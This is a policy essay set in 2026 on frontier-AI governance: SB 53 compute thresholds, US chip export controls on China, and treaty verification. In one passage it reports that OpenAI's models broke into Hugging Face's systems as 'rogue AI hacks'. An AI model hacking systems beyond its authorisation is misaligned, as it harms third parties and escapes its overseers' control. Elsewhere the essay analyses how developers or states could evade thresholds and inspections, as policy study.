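Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and four others with 6 × 10^25 each. Under SB 53, it is a large frontier developer and needs a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only the largest model. The company can release the other four without the reports that the law requires for a frontier model. If it loses control of one of the four and someone dies as a result, the law encourages the company to report the incident but doesn't require it to. The whistleblower protections are broader, covering catastrophic risks from any of the company's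 general-purpose models. All five models exceed the EU's compute threshold.

Further training adds to a model's compute total, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability, yet a developer could argue that the large model's compute doesn't count towards the small model's total.

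### Three developers

A large American company with a model above 10^26 operations has duties under all of these laws. In California, only the attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, for up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

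Even a company covered by SB 53 may not have to report a serious event. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had once opposed the law, but in August the company asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

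The second developer, a Chinese start-up with $60 million in revenue, trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights. It has no duties under SB 53. If it had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer, and publishing the weights would count as deploying the model. It would have to issue the short report and disclose critical incidents. But the state could not fine it for ignoring either duty, because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

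The EU has a stronger legal claim over the start-up. The start-up's model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the AI Act covers models supplied free of charge. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't extend to those with systemic risk. The Commission could fine the company or order it to withdraw the model from the EU market. Collecting the fine might be difficult if the company has no staff or assets in Europe, and a withdrawal order would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

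The third is a project run by the US government. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a state generally can't regulate a federal agency without the consent of Congress. If a private company did the work under contract, it would keep its duties under SB 53 except where they strictly conflicted with the contract. The officials who drafted the contract could therefore decide how much of SB 53 still applied. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a secret model would never reach the European market anyway. Only bodies within the federal government, such as Congress and the courts, could hold the project to any safety rules.

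All of the laws work best on the first developer. Even if every legislature kept its threshold up to date, the spread of open weights or government control would move dangerous models towards developers that the laws cover poorly or not at all.

### Gains that training compute doesn't count

A model can become more dangerous without further training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of improvement that can cause this. One comes from letting a model do more computation when it answers, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. With such a technique, a 4-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen3 matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

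Tools also improve what a model can do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Once someone publishes a method for combining a model with tools, others can easily copy it. An outside firm that builds such a system does not train a model, so it does not become a frontier developer under SB 53.

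Restricted data could have the largest effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as training with a thousand times more compute would have. If that held for a dangerous skill, a model trained with 10^23 operations could match one trained with 10^26. Governments hold much of the relevant data, such as classified work on weapons, so this gain matters most for the projects that state laws can't reach. But Goemans and colleagues concede that the gain is very hard to estimate because outsiders can't test it.

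Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers over the internet and no central body is in charge. Either way, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites periodically combine what the copies have learned. Newer algorithms have cut the communication this requires by a factor of up to 500.

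A training run keeps the same legal status when it is split up, because the operations still add up to the same total, but that total becomes harder to see. If a developer divided a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among six cloud companies, each would see only 2 × 10^25. Unless the companies compared records, none of them would know that its customer had crossed California's threshold. With decentralised training, it may also be unclear who the developer is.

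So far, distributed training is a smaller problem than better algorithms. INTELLECT-1, which was trained on computers on different continents, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion words and word fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word or fragment, so INTELLECT-1 needed about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of SB 53's threshold. Kryś and colleagues expect companies with large data centres to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt the same algorithms.

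### A first filter and its alternatives

Still, a compute threshold is an easy way to decide which developers deserve a closer look. Officials don't have to test thousands of models, and nearly every small firm can tell in advance that the law exempts it. Goemans and colleagues want to keep the rules based on models and add other kinds.

The right threshold depends on what happens to developers above it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. The bill would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and he expects it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that the threshold is about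 a hundredth of the leading models' compute.

Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakens that comparison. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took under 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Sacks is right that the threshold would cover smaller firms. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,200 H100-equivalents for ninety days, which would cost about $14 million at two dollars an hour each. Many start-ups can raise that much. Asking them to register and run a standard set of tests seems reasonable, but annual audits might be a heavy burden.

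Some proposals would replace compute with a measure of what a model can do. OpenAI wants developers above set capability thresholds to undergo regular outside assessments. Such thresholds target the danger directly, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and a developer could avoid the rule by testing badly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. As Kaplan points out, though, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't reflect whatever a model gains at that stage.

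Rules can also apply to a whole company, regardless of the size of each model. A California bill introduced by Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for self-improving AI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The limit would cover small models and unreleased work. It suits an industry with five leaders but would leave out fifteen if there were twenty. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) goes further and proposes baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

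Legislators could keep the existing thresholds and revise them often. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass with a two-thirds vote or by another special route. A new threshold recommended in January 2027 might therefore apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2027 would take 1.7 × 10^25 by then.

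Lowering the threshold by an automatic formula would avoid the delay, but it would not work for long. If California's threshold fell sixfold every year, after three years it would be 4.6 × 10^23 operations, which about 150 H100-equivalents could perform in ninety days. Universities and small firms could train models above that threshold, and officials would again have thousands of developers to consider. A falling threshold can keep a dangerous capability under supervision for a few years, but after that the law would have to rely on testing models' capabilities and controlling who may use the dangerous ones.

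## US export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mostly for military and economic reasons. These controls can affect Chinese developers even though a Californian law can't, because the developers need chips and the best ones come from companies that the US government can regulate. Some people who worry about AI safety support the controls for different reasons, which depend on China staying well behind in computing power.

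### Where governments can block the supply

American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most AI chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them using lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced wafers. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treats advanced wafers, packaging and memory as critical inputs.

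WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* counts five jurisdictions that control some part of this chain, none of which could replace another. China controls none of the critical stages. The US government can bar American companies from selling finished chips, and it claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It also needs help from allied governments to control lithography machines and memory. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking.

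Controls on finished chips limit what Chinese developers can use now, while controls on memory and machinery limit what Chinese chipmakers can produce later. The US government can loosen either set without loosening the other.

### Time to be careful, and chips that can be counted

The main safety argument for the controls is that they give leading developers more time for safety work. A developer with an eight-month lead can spend two months on extra testing and still be ahead, but one with a two-week lead can't. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra set it back about six weeks, and a developer with a lead of several months would still be ahead after a delay of that length.

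But export controls don't require American companies to use the lead they gain over China to work on safety. They also don't give these companies a lead over one another. Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, so Anthropic can't safely slow down and use its lead over Chinese developers unless OpenAI slows down too. The argument therefore works best alongside an agreed slowdown or a law that binds all the American developers.

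The other argument for export controls is that they keep it possible to count the world's AI chips. A few companies sell nearly all the advanced chips, and licences add a record of who bought them, which inspectors could use under a future treaty. Most of the chips are already easy to find. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

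### The rules in December 2026

The policy has changed direction several times since January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, under the outgoing Biden administration, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of some closed models' weights. In April the Trump administration tightened the rules by requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In May it announced it would not enforce the worldwide system.

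The US government then loosened the controls. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) traces the change to December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to "approved customers" in China. According to WireScreen, the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds in return.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously reviewed such sales under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip's memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second and its "total processing performance" is below 21,000. That score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the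 number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The H200 has the same speed and more memory, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

Sellers also have to meet conditions. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, an American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips from Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States to reach China.

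Another condition is that sales to China must not delay any American order. The shortage of chips makes this condition hard to meet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, though its backlog of orders for newer chips had already reached $500 billion in October 2025.

The US approved far more chips for sale to China than China received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). They cover nearly 900,000 chips in six months, including some for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*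 reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Beijing was less eager. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s only in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales under the licences in one quarter but announced that it had stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that revenue equals about 96,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the number approved.

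A rule that took effect on November 19 deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, which at 40 percent of full speed could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in ninety days, or 2.3 percent of a 10^26-operation training run. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group linked as one. It is less clear whether it would also cover a customer who rented 700 chips from each of twenty unrelated companies and trained one model across them.

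| Transaction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the US to China | Case-by-case review, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Faster chips to China | Presumption of denial |
| Chips for foreign data centres serving Chinese companies above the limit | Licence required |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence required, except for qualifying American-owned buyers |
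| The 2025 worldwide licensing system | Mostly repealed, including its control on model weights |

Another rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended it until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration is divided over the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pointedly notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The controls have not stayed constant for even a year, which makes them a weak basis for a safety plan that needs them to stay constant for five.

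### How much compute China has

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch uses customs records to track chips between countries and adds the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) separately estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI started with the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had produced, then divided those chips among owners using company accounts, spending figures and analysts' estimates. This method leaves out smuggled chips.

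Smuggling could explain much of the difference between the 5 and 10 percent estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. The total is therefore about 20 million, and China's 5 percent is about 1 million. The median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 chips, which would raise China's share to about 8 percent. The estimate's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million would give a share between 6 and 12 percent. The two studies also cover different periods, which could explain some of the difference. Neither share includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because one study counts chips by owner and the other by location. Chinese developers can therefore use more compute than either share implies.

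The evidence on smuggling is indirect. Epoch AI cites 2024 investigations by American news organisations, which found that banned chips were reaching China on a large scale. It also compares trade records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI hardware, it would have bought about 107,000 H100-equivalents at an assumed $30,000 each. This supports the claim that smuggling was large but doesn't show that it reached 660,000 H100-equivalents.

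If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. This weakens the argument that controls keep compute countable, because buyers who can't get a licence may turn to smugglers, who keep no public records. Stricter controls can slow China down while leaving inspectors knowing less about where its chips are.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can't yet replace the chips that US export controls keep out of China. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch based this projection on Huawei's plans for faster chips and the limits that export controls place on manufacturing. Without foreign memory, the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. WireScreen found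 that of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, two were trained on Chinese chips.

### The capability gap

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than you might expect from these figures. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score that accounts for each test's difficulty. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

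In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat the American model Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's own 35 tests. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared it with earlier American models in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index.

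The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half of its weight to coding and agentic tasks, which are among Kimi K3's strengths. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Epoch AI's index is probably the better guide to general capability, and by that measure Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Both estimates measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. A developer deciding how long it can delay needs to know how soon a rival will match its current best model. On past trends, scaling01 expected the fastest-improving Chinese companies to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview eight to nine months after its April release. American developers also keep some models private for weeks or months, so comparisons of public releases can understate their lead.

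### Why a sevenfold gap gives a lag of months

Based on the 72 and 10 percent estimates, the United States has about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If total compute grows at the same rate, China now has about as much as the United States had 26 months ago. If capability depended on hardware alone, Chinese models would be more than two years behind American ones.

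Better algorithms shorten the lag. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, that Chinese developers learn new methods as soon as American ones do, and that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest training runs. Over a year, China's compute grows 2.5-fold and the amount it needs to match today's American models falls to a sixth, which is enough to close a 15-fold gap. If the United States has *r* times as much compute as China, the lag is *t* years, where 15^*t* = *r*.

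| US compute relative to China's | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6 months |
| 7.2 times | 9 months |
| 15 times | 12 months |
| 30 times | 15 months |

The calculation is crude, but its estimate of nine months is close to the measured lag. It also implies that doubling the compute gap adds only about three months, so controls delay Chinese developers less than their supporters might hope. If American developers kept their best methods secret, the lag would grow, because Chinese developers would have to discover those methods for themselves. Openly published research helps outside scientists check safety claims, but it also shortens the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

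Distillation shortens it further. A developer can get some of the benefit of a stronger model's training without paying for it, either by training its own model on the stronger model's answers or by using the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced such copying to Chinese companies, but nobody outside those companies knows how much it helps.

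Since the autumn of 2025, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite using less compute. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but the evidence is indirect, and scaling01 offers other explanations. Followers can see which approaches have worked, and companies can train specifically for well-known tests. Some of the apparent progress may also come from selecting the two Chinese companies that improved fastest. If distillation does matter a great deal, chip controls won't address it, because companies can distill a model through ordinary access to it.

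Compute still limits how widely a country can use its models. With a seventh of the United States' chips, China could run roughly a seventh as many copies of an equally efficient model. As AI does more of the research on new AI, China's chip shortage could slow its developers more than it does today and increase their lag behind US developers.

Export controls can make it expensive to run a million copies of an open-weight model, but they do much less to stop a small group from misusing the model, because the group may need only one copy. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes and fit in the memory of about a dozen H200s.

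### Self-sufficiency and safety talks

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least by official chip speeds. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official sales. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement defending the decision to allow H200 sales, Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The hope is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them, leaving Huawei with fewer customers.

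Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei's main problem is making enough chips, not finding buyers. More sales give it money for research, but money can't easily replace the memory and machinery Huawei can't import. Events in 2026 also count against the critics. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing restricted them, and domestic chips continued to gain ground, as James reports. Beijing evidently wants its own industry whether or not American chips are available.

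China may want its own chip industry partly because Washington has already cut off supplies, and the halt in Nvidia's shipments will do little to reassure it. The controls have probably strengthened China's determination to be self-sufficient, though it isn't yet, and a few years of freer sales are unlikely to undo that determination. The critics' best option is for the US to sell finished chips while still withholding chipmaking machinery and memory. This would keep China dependent for longer but give its developers more compute now.

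The controls also appear to complicate talks on AI safety. In September 2026, a dispute over the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker added uncertainty to planned US-China talks (Pao, 2026, *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*). Trump and Xi's previous discussion of AI, in May, had ended with nothing signed, according to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

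Later that month, though, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The controls, which were still in force, did not prevent this modest step. A binding agreement would be harder. Washington has tightened and loosened the controls alongside its trade negotiations with Beijing, which makes it difficult to present them to China as a safety measure. The controls could also help a negotiator offer more chips in exchange for inspections, but only if Washington hadn't already allowed the sale of those chips for a share of the revenue.

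### What would break the strategy

If Washington allowed unrestricted chip sales, the US lead over China would shrink, though perhaps less than people expect. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if 660,000 is a third of its total. Delivering all 900,000 approved chips would raise that by about 45 percent, which would shorten China's lag by a month and a half on the calculation above. Unlimited sales of the newest chips would reduce the lead far more. Legal sales leave better records than smuggling, so they might help inspectors even as the lead disappeared. Deliveries are a better measure to watch than approvals, which greatly overstated sales in 2026. Deliveries above a million H100-equivalents in a year would be a clear warning, as would any increase in the processing limit of 21,000.

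A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips, so the United States would have few new chips to withhold from China. Epoch AI traced how each industry uses chips and estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as America's. The United States would also keep its larger stock of existing chips, but its advantage in new ones would shrink. If Nvidia's output fell by 90 percent and Huawei could still get enough memory to maintain its own production, Huawei's output would go from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 40 percent.

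One signpost is a rise in the price of war-risk insurance for ships calling at Taiwan. It might give only a few weeks' warning, but a chip factory takes years to build. Under the timing rule of assumption-based planning, any new factories outside Taiwan therefore have to be under construction before the signpost appears.

If China's own chips caught up, the controls would fail at both of their safety purposes. Chinese developers would no longer need American chips, and Washington would have no sales records for the ones they used. The best indicator is Huawei's output of AI compute as a share of Nvidia's. That share is now under 4 percent, and Epoch AI expects it to fall unless Huawei can get foreign memory. A rise above 10 percent would show that this forecast had failed. Large-scale Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory would be an earlier sign, because memory is one of the main things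 holding Huawei back. If China did catch up, the US would need Beijing's permission to count China's chips, and American negotiators would have much less to offer in return.

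## International limits on training and deterrence by sabotage

If China no longer needed American chips, the United States would have to persuade it to accept limits on AI or find another way to stop a dangerous project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt the most advanced AI training worldwide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

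Both plans work best while the United States and China are the only countries able to build the most capable AI. They also depend on dangerous projects being large enough for outsiders to notice.

### A ceiling on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think that nobody knows how to control superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) and that building it too early could kill everyone. Their treaty would postpone it until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades.

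The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre and can use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers can also train existing models further, using up to 10^23 operations.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous capability, and because algorithms will keep improving until a treaty takes effect. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025.

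Within 120 days, each country must bring every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners keep their chips and can keep running existing models. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they can't monitor must stop making AI chips.

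The treaty also bans some research, including work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Specialised work, such as AI for medical diagnosis, remains legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but better algorithms would keep making AI more capable if a treaty limited only compute. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

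The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. This arrangement suits a world with two AI powers, but it seriously weakens inspections. The council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspicious site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

As a last resort, the treaty lets any member with credible evidence attack a forbidden project with cyberweapons or military force, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A country whose request for an inspection was vetoed would have only sanctions and its own spies before resorting to an attack. It would be safer to let each of the two powers inspect the other several times a year without the other's consent.

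Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would go without useful AI, and authoritarian governments could misuse the monitoring. They also admit that no government is ready to sign.

### How inspectors would check

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides it into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers trained and used their models as declared, that those models have the properties the rules require, that the declarations cover everything known data centres did, and that there are no hidden data centres. A party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest.

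Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, or "layers":

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work explains a data centre's activity | Unsolved technical problems |
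| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The three methods that rely on people are closest to ready. A determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. If each of the six methods had an independent, even chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 98 percent. With only the three that rely on people, it would be 87.5 percent. The real figure for those three would be lower because they are not independent: a government that frightens its staff into silence defeats both whistleblowing and interviews.

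These methods are also better suited to a looser treaty than the one Scher and colleagues want. Baker and colleagues designed them to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, and a forbidden training run of 10^24 operations would be less than 0.1% of that. Baker and colleagues warn that small-scale uses of a model could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and presumably so could a small training run. Chip records or network taps might catch it, but those methods need the most development.

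Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good monitoring features inside chips would take two to five years to develop. Until those tools exist, inspectors could fit slower connections between chips. This would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training with 2025 algorithms needs far more communication between chips. If that failed, inspectors could make sure the chips stayed switched off, at great economic cost.

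An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is more optimistic. One of its schemes combines special-purpose hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Together, these could test a country's claims without exposing its secrets. The report concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment.

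Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues propose interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations and records of where former AI researchers work. These measures could expose a large programme, but a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be very hard to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains that a durable halt must address this problem because advances in algorithms or data could make up for limits on compute.

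### How much hidden hardware an agreement can tolerate

A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, would take 29 days to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues calculate 11.7 days because they assume a faster number format and more efficient use of the chips.

Smugglers may have brought 660,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. Perfectly connected, these chips could perform 10^26 operations in 4.4 days, but their actual connections are imperfect, and many may be in large data centres where inspectors might find them. A more useful estimate is the minimum number of chips a cheat would need if it were willing to train slowly.

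| Operations in the forbidden run | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 7,900 |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching a year-long run of 10^26 operations, but would probably miss one of 10^24. Scher and colleagues also expect it to take up to two years to locate all the clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, by which time a cheat with 80 chips could have finished a forbidden run.

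Inspectors would need good intelligence on where to look, because the treaty allows at most 20 inspections of suspicious sites per country each year. If 200 buildings could plausibly house a secret project, inspecting 20 of them at random would give a 10 percent chance of finding it.

The agreement could still work if the ceiling leaves a wide safety margin. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train, each country could hide several thousand chips and still be unable to train one within a year. To leave China with fewer than 7,900 of its smuggled chips, inspectors would have to account for 98.8 percent of them. The number that could safely stay hidden may be somewhat higher, because chips break and developers need many experiments before a final run. On Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, though, every chip count in the table falls by about 60 percent.

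Better algorithms would soon use up this margin. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell sixfold a year, the tolerance would drop from 7,900 chips to 1,300 after one year and 220 after two. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would drop to 2,600 and then 880. The limits on chips therefore depend on the limits on research, which are the hardest for inspectors to check.

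### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He helped write the treaty and uses it as his standard. He identifies 15 pathways, sorts them into four groups, and judges how hard each pathway would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
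|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI, including longer computation when a model answers | Distributed training; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and spread without people | | |
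| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The development of a dangerous model is the most important threshold for a treaty, because inspectors then have to monitor which models people run as well as which ones they train. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and no developer can prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all.

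Current models may already be catastrophically dangerous by Barnett's definition, which includes any model that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem capable of such work, but METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that current models already speed up AI research there. If current models do meet Barnett's definition, a treaty that polices only training is already out of date.

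AI development might spread to more countries, each with its own demands. Other states might become less closely aligned with the United States or China, so that the two could no longer bring their allies into an agreement. A war between the United States and China would end talks and give both a stronger reason to build advanced AI.

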